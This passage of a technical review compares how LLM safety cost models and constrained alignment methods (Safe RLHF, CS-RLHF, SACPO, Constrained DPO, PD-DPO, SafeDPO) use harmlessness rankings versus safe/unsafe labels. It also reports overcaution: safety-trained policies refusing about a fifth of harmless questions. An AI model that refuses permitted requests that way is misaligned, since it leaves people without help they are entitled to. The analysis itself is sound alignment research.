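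### What happened when the rankings were missing

According to Dai and colleagues, rankings give the direction of improvement, and labels set the zero point that the Lagrange multiplier needs. They say that without the labels, the multiplier can't be updated and the method reduces to a fixed-weight penalty, which had already done worse in their experiments.

An experiment without the rankings used the logits of a safety classifier as the cost when training Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 judged the trained model more harmless than the original, but the improvement was much smaller than with the combined cost model. The paper shows the size of the difference only in a chart.

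This is the most direct evidence that rankings help, but it isn't strong, because it comes from one small 2023 model and one automated judge. The measure may also have favoured the rankings. GPT-4 judged which of two responses was more harmless, which is closer to what the rankings recorded than to what the labels recorded. A policy trained on labels might produce just as few unsafe responses and still lose such comparisons because its safe responses are curt. Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers count unsafe responses for their main models, and the share fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% after the third round, but they report the ablation only as win rates.

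The scale of the costs could also explain a weak result. Each update of the multiplier depends on the distance between average cost and the limit, so if a classifier's logits are half as large, the multiplier changes more slowly under the same settings. The weak result could then come from how the multiplier was tuned rather than from information missing from the labels. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to rescale the logits or tune the step size separately for each cost model.

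### A cost model trained on 2,500 labels

The method in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, called CS-RLHF, has no rankings in its cost model. Its developers took LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a dialogue model from Meta, added a classification layer and fine-tuned that layer together with the last six layers of the network. The training data consist of 2,500 prompt–response pairs that people had labelled safe or unsafe. The loss is binary cross-entropy, the same logistic loss as the label terms above. The cost is the predicted probability that the response is unsafe, so it lies between 0 and 1, with the boundary at 0.5. (CS-RLHF also replaces the Lagrange multiplier with a fixed rectified penalty, a separate change.)

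Converting logits to probabilities nearly erases the differences between clearly unsafe responses. Logits of 5 and 7, for example, become costs of 0.993 and 0.999. A policy trained against such a cost gains very little by moving from a severe harm to a lesser one, unless the classifier is unsure whether the lesser one is unsafe.

The developers chose their data to correct a fault they found in the older Safe RLHF cost model, which reacts to alarming words more than to meaning. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response says that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and suggests a locksmith. The older model scores the response 0.80, which counts as unsafe because the boundary is at zero. The new one gives it 0.05, which is safe. The older model also scores a refusal that calls social engineering dangerous and unethical as unsafe, at 0.70.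 The 2,500 pairs therefore include ordinary harmless responses, safe responses that contain sensitive terms (such as an educational answer about ethical hacking), and harmful responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

To compare the two cost models, the researchers drew 1,000 prompts from their own test set and had both the Safe RLHF policy and the CS-RLHF policy respond. Both cost models scored every response, and human experts judged the responses for safety. The table shows the results. Precision is the share of passed responses that the experts judged safe.

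| Responses from | Cost model | Passed as safe | Confirmed safe | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 786 | 714 | 90.8% |
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 91.5% |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 898 | 842 | 93.8% |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 | 94.3% |

The two cost models are about equally precise, but the newer one passes far more responses. The experts confirmed that at least 714 of the 1,000 Safe RLHF responses were safe, and the older model passed only 86 of the safe ones, or at most 12%. On the CS-RLHF responses, it passed at most 26% of the safe ones. A cost model this strict would penalize a policy for most of its acceptable responses.

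*Certifiable Safe RLHF* describes the result as about 92% agreement with human judgement and an eightfold gain in identifying unsafe responses, but neither description fits the table well. The 92% matches the newer model's precision over both sets of responses, and the older model's precision, calculated the same way, is 93.5%. The factor of eight is the ratio between two counts of responses passed as *safe*, 786 and 94.

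The table also gives expert verdicts only for responses that a cost model passed. The newer model rejected 214 Safe RLHF responses, and the table doesn't show how many of them were unsafe. If all were unsafe, the model passed every safe response. If all were safe, then 92.8% of the 1,000 responses were safe, and the model's precision of 90.8% would be slightly worse than passing responses at random. The true number is presumably somewhere in between.

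### The XSTest scores

The second evaluation used XSTest, a public set of 450 prompts. Some are harmless but contain words that sound dangerous, and others are harmful. A good model answers the first kind and refuses the second. As before, both policies responded to the prompts and both cost models scored the responses.

The newer cost model gave the Safe RLHF responses a score of 0.91, the older one gave them 0.07, and human judges gave them 0.89. For the CS-RLHF responses, the scores were 0.96, 0.32 and 0.92, respectively. Because even the human scores are below 1, the score seems to reflect how many responses each judge considers appropriate, so it depends on both the judge and the policy. Each cost model should therefore be compared with the human judges. The newer one is close to them but somewhat more lenient, while the older one scores the responses much lower.

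The cost model and the human judges could reach similar totals and still disagree on individual responses. For the CS-RLHF responses, the cost model counted 241 correct answers to harmless prompts and the human judges counted 225, so they disagreed on at least 16 responses, and possibly more, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel in a total.

The older model's low results raise a different doubt. On the Safe RLHF responses, its labels counted only 14 correct refusals of harmful prompts, while the human judges counted 179. Oversensitivity to dangerous words might well lead the model to label some refusals unsafe, since refusals often name the danger. But it would be strange for it to label nearly all of them unsafe, because Dai and colleagues trained it on data in which refusals count as safe.

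The results on the 1,000 prompts are also hard to reconcile with the original paper. The Safe RLHF policy learned to keep its average cost low, and the cost model that Dai and colleagues used for evaluation placed most of its later responses below zero. Their cost models put 85% to 96% of held-out responses on the correct side of zero. In the CS-RLHF comparison, however, the Safe RLHF cost model rejected 906 of 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF policy. A fault in the loss should have shown up in the original tests too. Unfamiliar prompts, a different version of the model or different text formatting would explain the discrepancy better.

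Some of the older model's errors could also come from a misplaced zero, the cut-off between safe and unsafe. If the model ranked the new responses reasonably well but scored them all too high, a developer could correct this by moving the cut-off, using a few hundred labels and no retraining. If it ranked them badly, moving the cut-off would not help. Comparing both models' errors at a range of cut-offs would distinguish these cases.

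### Why the comparison doesn't isolate the labels

Even if the newer cost model is much better, the absence of rankings is only one of several differences between the two.

| | Safe RLHF cost model | CS-RLHF cost model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting network | LLaMA-7B, pretrained only | LLaMA-2-7B-chat, already tuned for dialogue |
| Annotations | harmlessness pairs with a label on each response | 2,500 responses with labels |
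| Meaning of "unsafe" | a risk in any of 14 categories | any content that could help misuse, whatever the user's intent |
| Difficult cases | new attack prompts from the second round | jailbreaks, and safe responses with alarming words |
| Cost scale | any number, boundary at 0 | 0 to 1, boundary at 0.5 |

The starting network could matter a good deal, because LLaMA-2-7B-chat had already been through Meta's safety training and had probably learned a lot about harmful requests before it was trained on any of the 2,500 pairs. The choice of training examples is at least as plausible an explanation for the better handling of alarming words. A classifier trained on labels, like a ranking model, can learn to react to keywords if most of the training responses that contain them are unsafe. Safe responses with alarming words break that association, and they would also do so in the label terms of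 the Safe RLHF loss.

The 1,000 test prompts came from the CS-RLHF researchers' own collection. A test set built with the same aims as the training set favours the model trained on that training set. XSTest is fairer in this respect because it is an outside benchmark that was not used in training.

The policies trained with the two cost models also differ. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, the CS-RLHF cost model classified 106 responses from the CS-RLHF policy as safe, compared with 22 from the Safe RLHF policy. The same cost model was also used to train the CS-RLHF policy. Human judges found a smaller advantage on a different set of 1,172 prompts. They preferred the CS-RLHF response for harmlessness in 677 cases and the Safe RLHF response in 455, with 40 ties. For helpfulness, they favored CS-RLHF by 602 to 503, with 67 ties.

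These results show that a cost model without rankings can be used to train a policy that people find at least as harmless as one from Safe RLHF. But the improvement may not have come from dropping the rankings, because CS-RLHF also used a different penalty. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* leaves separating the effects of the cost model and the penalty to future work.

Safe RLHF policies' excessive refusals may not be due to its cost model. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, reran Safe RLHF on newer open models and measured how often the resulting policies refused harmless factual questions. They refused 21.2% of the questions, compared with 6.5% and 6.7% for two baselines based on DPO. But Reward Soup, which has no cost limit, refused 18.9%. It trains one policy for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then averages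 their weights. Liang and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning optimizes the harmlessness score too strongly and makes the policy overcautious. That can happen with any imperfect score, whether or not it was trained on rankings.

### Can rankings push a safe response over the boundary?

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also gives a theoretical argument against rankings that doesn't depend on the experiments. A prompt with $K$ responses has $K$ labels but $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of labels. Even when two responses are both safe, the ranking term pushes the cost of the less safe one above that of the other. With enough comparisons, the paper argues, this effect outweighs the label and raises a safe response's cost above zero.

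The paper's toy example has a very safe response $y_1$ with a cost fixed at $C_1=-0.9$, and a safe but slightly worse response $y_2$ whose cost $C_2$ the model must learn. With $N$ comparisons in which $y_2$ comes out as more harmful than $y_1$, and $K$ label terms for $y_2$, the part of the loss that depends on $C_2$ is

$$-N\log\sigma(C_2-C_1)-K\log\sigma(-C_2).$$

The first part pushes $C_2$ up, away from $C_1$, and the second pushes it down, below zero. At the minimum, the two forces balance:

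$$N\,\sigma(C_1-C_2)=K\,\sigma(C_2).$$

Five responses make ten comparisons, so $N/K=2$. Solving the equation gives $C_2\approx 0.12$, which is slightly on the unsafe side, although its label is "safe". The paper rounds this to 0.1.

The result depends on how often the loss counts each label. In the loss that Dai and colleagues give, every pair has two label terms, one for each response. With five responses to a prompt, $y_2$ appears in four pairs and has one ranking term and one label term in each. Adding responses increases both kinds of term equally, so the ratio for $y_2$ stays at 1:1.

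The following calculation is in neither paper, but it is short. With $N=K$, the balance condition becomes $\sigma(C_1-C_2)=\sigma(C_2)$, and therefore

$$C_2=\frac{C_1}{2}=-0.45.$$

The response $y_2$ stays on the safe side, halfway between $y_1$ and the boundary, because the loss compares it equally often with each. It stays on the safe side for any number of pairs, as long as every response ranked less harmful than $y_2$ has a negative cost. The label terms then outweigh the ranking terms at zero, so the minimum for $y_2$ lies below zero.

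The objection would still apply if a developer rewrote the loss to count each label once per response but every comparison separately. Even then, the example depends on holding $C_1$ at −0.9. A cost model learns both numbers, so it can satisfy the ranking by lowering $C_1$ instead of raising $C_2$. Lowering $C_1$ also reduces the loss from the safe label on $y_1$. At costs of −6 and −2.4, for instance, the model rates $y_2$ as much more harmful than $y_1$ and both as clearly safe, so the rankings and the labels do not conflict.

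Only the penalty on squared costs stops $C_1$ and $C_2$ from falling further. With two ranking terms for each label term and a penalty of 0.01 times the average squared cost, the minimum is at about $C_1=-6.0$ and $C_2=-2.4$. So when $C_1$ is free, the cost of $y_2$ is well below zero, rather than the 0.12 that the same 2:1 ratio gives with $C_1$ fixed.

A real network has less freedom than the toy example allows. It uses the same weights for every prompt, and Dai and colleagues trained for only two passes over the data, so it may not lower $C_1$ far enough. Annotators also make mistakes, and a ranking that contradicts a label pulls the cost in the opposite direction. Safe responses can receive positive costs in practice, as the lock-picking example shows, but the toy example gives no reason to think that the loss makes this inevitable or that it must get worse as the dataset grows.

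A second calculation in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* is meant to show that the Safe RLHF loss heavily penalises a cost model that is already right. It takes a safe response with a cost of −0.92 and an unsafe one with 2.61, and reports a loss of 12.2. But it enters the safe response as $y_w$, the place that Dai and colleagues reserve for the more harmful one. The ranking term then penalises the correct order. With the responses the right way round, the loss is about 0.44, nearly all of it from the label terms. (Even the reversed order gives only about 4.0 when the numbers go into the printed formula.)

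### Which loss did the PKU-SafeRLHF cost model use?

*PKU-SafeRLHF*, the later dataset paper from the Peking University group, could have supplied better evidence, but it describes the cost model inconsistently. Ji and colleagues introduce the loss as the pairwise comparison loss with classification terms added, as in Safe RLHF, but the formula that follows contains only the two classification terms. Later in the paper, they say the cost model was trained with a pairwise ranking loss.

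The models trained with this cost model had harmlessness win rates between 86.5% and 94.0% over their starting models. If the formula is complete, labels alone produced those results, and the case for rankings is much weaker. If the ranking term was left out of the formula by mistake, the results show only that labels and rankings work together.

Ji and colleagues almost certainly used the label terms in training. They asked people to grade the safety of responses on a scale where 3 or below means unsafe, and compared the grades with the costs. The costs fell as the safety grades rose, and a cost of zero lined up with the boundary between grades 3 and 4. Comparisons alone would have left the position of zero to chance. The paper's wording suggests that training also used the ranking term and that the printed formula leaves it out, but the paper doesn't confirm this.

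The dataset would allow a much cleaner test than any of these, because it has both labels and harmlessness rankings for the same responses. A developer could train the same network twice on identical text, once with the ranking term and once without, and put the costs on the same scale. Accuracy on held-out labels would show whether rankings move the boundary between safe and unsafe. Accuracy on held-out pairs in which both responses have the same label would show how much of the order within the safe and unsafe groups a classifier learns without rankings. The developer could then train a policy against each cost model, with the same penalty, to see whether that order changes what the policy writes.

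## What can be trained from harmlessness preferences alone?

A developer can train a policy from harmlessness preferences alone if the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is fixed in advance. These preferences don't reliably determine a cost model's zero point, but with $\lambda$ fixed, the best policy depends only on cost differences between responses to the same prompt, which comparisons can supply. The developer needs labels or grades to find the $\lambda$ that meets a particular limit.

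### The best policy for a fixed multiplier

With $\lambda$ fixed, the constrained problem turns into an ordinary one, which is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)-\lambda C(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right).$$

This is the objective behind DPO with $R-\lambda C$ in place of the reward, and its solution has the same form. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, derive it as

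$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_\lambda(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\big(R(x,y)-\lambda C(x,y)\big)\Big),$$

where $Z_\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To check that this is the best policy, solve the formula for $R-\lambda C$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda\right)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log Z_\lambda(x)\right].$$

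The second term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are identical, so the maximum is at $\pi=\pi_\lambda$.

Adding a function of the prompt, $f(x)$, to every cost multiplies each response's weight by $\exp(-\lambda f(x)/\beta)$. It multiplies $Z_\lambda(x)$, the sum of those weights, by the same factor, so the two factors cancel. The unknown constant that comparisons leave in the cost therefore has no effect on the policy.

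Shifting the costs does affect the choice of $\lambda$. Suppose the four responses to the water-company prompt have rewards of 1 (complaint procedure), 0 (refusal), 2 (abusive messages) and 4 (poisoning plan), the reference model gives each a probability of 25%, and $\beta=1$. For the original costs (−3, −1, 1 and 5) and the two shifted versions, the table shows the smallest $\lambda$ that brings the average cost down to a limit of zero, and how often the resulting policy writes the poisoning plan.

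| Costs | Smallest $\lambda$ that meets the limit | Poisoning plans |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted by −2 | 0.28 | 51% |
| Original | 0.45 | 25% |
| Shifted by +2 | 0.72 | 5% |

All three rows give the same policy for any given $\lambda$. But a developer who sets $\lambda$ by comparing the average cost with zero could end up in any of the three.

Comparisons can support a relative limit, such as a requirement that a policy's average cost be at least 3 lower than the reference model's. Comparisons leave the costs for each prompt undetermined up to a constant shift, but this shift cancels when we subtract one average from the other over the same prompts. A policy can meet such a limit and still be too harmful if the reference model was harmful enough.

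### SACPO: helpfulness first, then harmlessness

DPO can't use the formula for $\pi_\lambda$ directly. It needs pairs ranked by $R-\lambda C$, whereas the annotators ranked helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, get around this by training in two stages. Their method, SACPO, uses the fact that the exponential of a sum is a product. If $\pi_R$ is the best policy for helpfulness alone, then

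$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_R(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{C(x,y)}{\beta/\lambda}\Big).$$

This has the form of an ordinary DPO solution in which $\pi_R$ is the reference model, $-C$ is the reward and $\beta/\lambda$ is the KL coefficient. The developer therefore runs DPO on the helpfulness pairs with coefficient $\beta$ to get $\pi_R$, and then runs it again on the harmlessness pairs. With $y_s$ for the less harmful response and $y_h$ for the more harmful one, the loss in the safety stage is

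$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x)}{\pi_R(y_s\mid x)}-\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_h\mid x)}{\pi_R(y_h\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ appears only in the ratio $\beta/\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ makes the ratio smaller, so the policy has to move further from $\pi_R$ to fit the same preferences. The expression inside $\sigma$ must reach about 3 to give an annotator's choice a predicted probability of 95%. This requires a difference between the two log ratios of about 30 at $\beta/\lambda=0.1$ and about 300 at $\beta/\lambda=0.01$.

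The helpfulness and harmlessness datasets can have different prompts, and a developer can apply the safety stage to a model that someone else has already trained to be helpful. The order of the stages sometimes affected the results, although in theory it doesn't matter. When the harmlessness stage came first, one setting produced a policy that won only 42.8% of helpfulness comparisons against the starting model.

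SACPO does not calculate $\lambda$ from a safety limit. Wachi and colleagues chose not to update $\lambda$ during training because each update would require another round of policy optimization and a noisy evaluation of the result. Instead, they fixed $\beta$ at 0.1 and tried $\lambda$ values of 1, 2, 4 and 10. They also tested P-SACPO, a variant that needs less compute. It trains one policy with a deliberately high $\lambda$ of 10, then averages its weights with those of $\pi_R$ in different proportions to produce intermediate policies without further training.

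Their theory bounds how far the policy can exceed the limit. But this bound assumes that the policy's estimated average safety already meets the limit, which harmlessness preferences can't establish. The bound also grows exponentially with the gap between the chosen $\lambda$ and the correct one.

The experiments used Alpaca-7B and the PKU-SafeRLHF preferences. GPT-4 compared each trained policy with the starting model on 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and 83 red-teaming prompts for harmlessness. The researchers used separate prompt sets because GPT-4 tended to also rate safer answers to dangerous questions as more helpful. The table gives win rates.

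| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness pairs only | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| Harmlessness pairs only | 60.5% | 81.1% |
| SACPO, $\lambda=4$ | 68.5% | 80.5% |
| P-SACPO, 75% weight on the safer policy | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Safe RLHF, first round | 59.6% | 69.2% |

Training on harmlessness pairs alone made the model more helpful as well as safer, possibly because the annotation guide ranks an answer with advice above a flat refusal. Adding the helpfulness stage raised helpfulness by eight points and barely reduced harmlessness.

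SACPO, which used no safety labels, also beat the first-round Safe RLHF policy on both measures. With only 83 prompts, the sampling error on each harmlessness figure is about five points, so the advantage is probably real but its size is uncertain. Win rates can't show whether any of these policies stayed within a limit on harm.

### When both responses are unsafe

A harmlessness preference raises the less harmful response relative to the more harmful one, even if both are unacceptable. Suppose a dataset has only one pair for the water-company prompt, in which the abusive messages beat the poisoning plan. Here are two policies that DPO can't tell apart on this pair:

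| | Complaint procedure or refusal | Abusive messages | Poisoning plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Policy 1 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Policy 2 | 95% | 4% | 1% |

Both policies make the abusive messages four times as likely as the poisoning plan, so both have a loss of 0.626 at $\beta=0.1$. Yet Policy 1 gives an unsafe response half the time, and produces the abusive messages more often than the reference model. The comparison does not favour Policy 2, because it doesn't show how either response compares with a refusal.

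Another pair in which the refusal beats the abusive messages would fix this. Comparisons for other prompts may help too, since the network uses the same weights for all of them. The problem is greatest when every response to a prompt is unsafe, which is likely for prompts that a poorly trained model always answers. In online training, unlike training on a fixed dataset, the policy may eventually write a safe response, which the cost model can then score.

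A developer could use the safety labels in *BeaverTails* to find and drop pairs in which both responses are unsafe, but would then lose the information that, for example, abusive messages are less harmful than a poisoning plan. The argument for dropping these pairs is based on the form of the loss function, not on an experiment that measured the damage from training on them.

### The same safety stage with unpaired labels

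Wachi and colleagues also replaced DPO in the safety stage with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable. KTO takes the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, and compares this with a baseline that depends on the policy's overall KL divergence from the reference model. The loss falls as the ratio rises above the baseline for desirable responses and drops below it for undesirable ones.

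Both versions started from the policy trained on helpfulness pairs, which had win rates of 79.2% for helpfulness and 49.0% for harmlessness.

| $\lambda$ | DPO: helpfulness | DPO: harmlessness | KTO: helpfulness | KTO: harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 57.2% | 66.0% | 52.4% |
| 2 | 72.2% | 69.7% | 55.6% | 53.0% |
| 4 | 68.5% | 80.5% | 47.9% | 49.1% |
| 10 | 62.7% | 79.3% | 49.8% | 45.4% |

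At its best, KTO improved harmlessness by four points, which is within sampling error, and lost 24 points of helpfulness. Increasing the safety weight $\lambda$ mostly made the policy safer with DPO, as expected, but with KTO harmlessness was lowest at the highest $\lambda$.

How strongly this result favors comparisons over binary labels depends on where KTO's marks came from. They could have come from the safety labels in *PKU-SafeRLHF* or from its harmlessness pairs, if the developer split each pair and marked the less harmful response desirable and the other undesirable. Splitting a pair of unsafe responses would teach KTO that one of them is desirable outright, and splitting a pair of safe ones would teach it to avoid a safe response. This could explain why KTO hardly reduced harm. If the marks did come from the pairs, the experiment compared two uses of the same preferences and did not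 test safety labels.

Even if the marks came from the safety labels, the comparison would still involve different training methods as well as different kinds of annotation. KTO also did worse on helpfulness, winning 67.8% of comparisons while DPO won 79.2%. Both methods used the same learning rate and number of passes over the data, which may have suited DPO better. Wachi and colleagues suspect that KTO is a poor fit for safety training but do not identify the reason. A cleaner test would use the recorded safety labels to train with several label-based losses, each tuned separately.

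### Constrained DPO: where the labels come back in

Constrained DPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, does adjust $\lambda$ to meet a limit. It starts with a trained reward model and a trained cost model, which score both responses in every pair of the dataset. Each round then has three steps:

1. For each pair, mark the response with the higher $R-\lambda C$ as preferred.
2. Train a policy with DPO on the relabelled pairs.
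3. Have this policy write four responses to each of 1,000 prompts, average their costs, and update the multiplier: $\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\alpha\,(\mathbb{E}[C]-d)$.

An unknown shift in the costs cancels in the first two steps but not in the third. If every cost were too high by 2, the shift would add 0.08 to every update of $\lambda$ at the paper's step size of 0.04. In the experiment, $\lambda$ settled at only about 0.4.

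The cost model was trained with the Safe RLHF loss, so safety labels determine its zero point. Constrained DPO therefore trains each policy on preferences but relies on binary labels to choose among the policies. For relabelling, the theory requires drawing the preferred response at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so that either response in a close pair can be preferred. To save computation, the implementation always picks the higher-scoring response, which loses information about the size of its advantage.

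The experiment used Llama-2-7B, 15,000 *BeaverTails* pairs and a limit of zero. The reward and cost models then scored responses to 2,000 test prompts.

| Policy | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO for helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Safe RLHF, first round | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| Constrained DPO, $\lambda=1$ | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Constrained DPO, $\lambda=0.4$ | 4.26 | −0.58 |

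The last policy has the highest reward of those that meet the limit. However, the same cost model produced these scores, relabelled the pairs and set $\lambda$, so the test can't reveal whether the model's zero is in the wrong place. The first-round Safe RLHF policy also started from a different model, Alpaca-7B, and its very low cost suggests that its trainers stopped well inside the limit.

### What later methods changed

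SACPO and Constrained DPO both date from 2024. A successor, PD-DPO, combines parts of each. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, first train a policy $\pi_R$ on helpfulness pairs. They then use it to supply the reward differences in a loss on harmlessness pairs:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\Big(\log\frac{\pi_R(y_h\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_h\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_R(y_s\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_s\mid x)}+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_s\mid x)}\Big)\right)\right].$$

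The reference model appears twice for each response with opposite signs, so it cancels, which leaves exactly the loss in SACPO's safety stage. For a fixed $\lambda$, PD-DPO is therefore the same method as SACPO, derived differently. Du and colleagues report that PD-DPO outperforms SACPO, but their version with $\lambda=4$ and $\beta=0.1$ has the same $\beta/\lambda$ ratio, 0.025, as the SACPO model they tested. Any advantage of that version must come from other training choices, such as the learning rate, or from chance.

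PD-DPO introduces a new way to update $\lambda$. After each round, the policy generates a sample of responses, and several annotators label each one safe or unsafe. If a fraction $p$ of them label a response unsafe, its estimated cost is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the average over the sample determines the next $\lambda$. This supplies the missing cost level without a cost model. The method needs many labels per response, however, because the formula gives an infinite cost whenever the annotators are unanimous, unless the developer caps it.

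Du and colleagues didn't run this version, because collecting human labels during training is expensive. They either fixed $\lambda$ between 1 and 4 or updated it with a public cost model from the Safe RLHF project. The theory sets the limit at zero, but when they used the cost model, they tuned the limit by trial, much like $\lambda$, and chose 1.495 as a good balance.

Results were very sensitive to the limit. Raising it from 1.4 to 1.6 increased the average helpfulness score from −12.3 to 1.7 and lowered the harmlessness score from 2.5 to −5.6. At 1.495, helpfulness was −10.0 and harmlessness was −3.0, both far below the scores of the policy with $\lambda$ fixed at 3 (0.1 and 10.6). These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that updating $\lambda$ greatly improves performance, so the result with fixed $\lambda$ is better supported.

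Outside language modeling, *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) uses comparisons and labels for different purposes. It deals with agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. Its preference data show only which of two trajectory segments is safer. Binary labels on a random sample of whole trajectories show whether each one exceeded its cost budget, and the method uses these labels only for calibration. The experiments derived both signals from the benchmark's cost function, so they don't test what happens when annotators make mistakes.

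A language-model developer could divide the work similarly by training several policies on harmlessness preferences, each with a different $\lambda$, and then labelling a random sample of each policy's responses. With a thousand labels per policy, the developer could estimate its share of unsafe responses to within about three percentage points. The sample has to come from the trained policies because the share in the original dataset reflects the models that wrote those responses. Li and colleagues address the same problem in their robot tasks by labelling a few new trajectories during policy training and fine-tuning the cost model on them, so that its boundary stays accurate as the policy changes.

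## What can be trained directly from safe/unsafe labels?

A developer can train a policy from helpfulness preferences and a safe/unsafe label on each response, without a cost model or harmlessness rankings. The labels mark the responses the policy must avoid, and the preferences rank the others. SafeDPO, the main method of this kind, uses the labels to rearrange preference pairs and then runs a slightly modified DPO on them.

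### A limit on every response

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, return to the constraint that Dai and colleagues first wrote down and then replaced with a limit on the average:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c(x,y)\le 0\ \text{ for every response the policy can write.}$$

A policy meets this limit only if it gives every unsafe response zero probability. The constraint depends only on the sign of the cost, which a binary label records, so here the labels contain all the information needed to specify it.

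To solve the problem, Kim and colleagues set the reward of every unsafe response to minus infinity. The usual DPO solution then becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is safe,}\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } y \text{ is unsafe.}\end{cases}$$

This is the best policy for helpfulness, with the unsafe responses removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one. It exists only if the reference model gives safe responses at least some minimum probability on every prompt. Kim and colleagues consider this a mild assumption because a refusal is always possible.

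For the water-company prompt, the rewards are again 1 for the complaint procedure (A), 0 for the refusal (B), 2 for the abusive messages (C) and 4 for the poisoning plan (D). If the reference model gives each response a probability of 25% and $\beta=1$, the best policy writes A 73% of the time and B 27%. Under a limit of zero on average cost, the best policy for the same prompt wrote the poisoning plan in a quarter of its responses.

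### Which pairs survive

SafeDPO applies one of three rules to each helpfulness pair:

- If the preferred response is safe, keep the pair as it is.
- If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them.
- If both are unsafe, drop the pair.

The rewards above rank the four responses D, C, A, B for helpfulness. The rules change the six comparisons as follows.

| Helpfulness comparison | Labels | Comparison used in training |
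|---|---|---|
| D over C | both unsafe | none |
| D over A | unsafe, safe | A over D |
| D over B | unsafe, safe | B over D |
| C over A | unsafe, safe | A over C |
| C over B | unsafe, safe | B over C |
| A over B | both safe | A over B |

Five comparisons remain, and four of them are reversed. They rank both safe responses above both unsafe ones and order the safe ones by helpfulness. None compares the abusive messages with the poisoning plan.

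### What the margin does

SafeDPO also adds a margin $\Delta$ to the loss. Write $u$ for the gap between the two responses in the DPO loss,

$$u=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},$$

and let $m$ be 1 for a mixed-safety pair and 0 for a pair of safe responses. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SafeDPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(u-m\Delta\big)\right],$$

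where the average runs over the rearranged pairs. With $\Delta=0$ it is the ordinary DPO loss. Its gradient is

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma\big(m\Delta-u\big)\,\nabla_\theta u\right],$$

where $\nabla_\theta u$ is the change to the network that widens the gap fastest.

The margin affects only mixed-safety pairs. It changes their weight, $\sigma(m\Delta-u)$, but not the direction in which they push the policy. The table shows this weight at three stages of training.

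| Gap $u$ | $\Delta=0$ | $\Delta=2$ | $\Delta=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Without a margin, a pair has little influence on the policy once the gap reaches 3. With $\Delta=10$, the setting in the main experiments, the pair still has almost its full influence at that gap. At $\beta=0.1$, a gap of 10 means the ratio between the two responses' probabilities has changed by a factor of $e^{100}$.

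Kim and colleagues prove that $\Delta$ doesn't change the best policy, since that policy already gives unsafe responses zero probability. Real training stops long before reaching that policy, so $\Delta$ still affects the result. At $\Delta=50$ the model became less helpful. They attribute this to the large margin, which makes the weight approximately 1, so training pushes unsafe responses down at full strength and can degrade the model's output. But at $\Delta=10$ the weight already starts above 0.9999, so the difference at 50 must be how long the full-strength push lasts.

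The margin $\Delta$ is the same for every mixed-safety pair. A must beat the abusive messages by as much as it must beat the poisoning plan, and both pairs have the same weight at the start of training. A margin that grew with severity would treat the two pairs differently, but setting it would require severity grades.

### What happens among the unsafe responses

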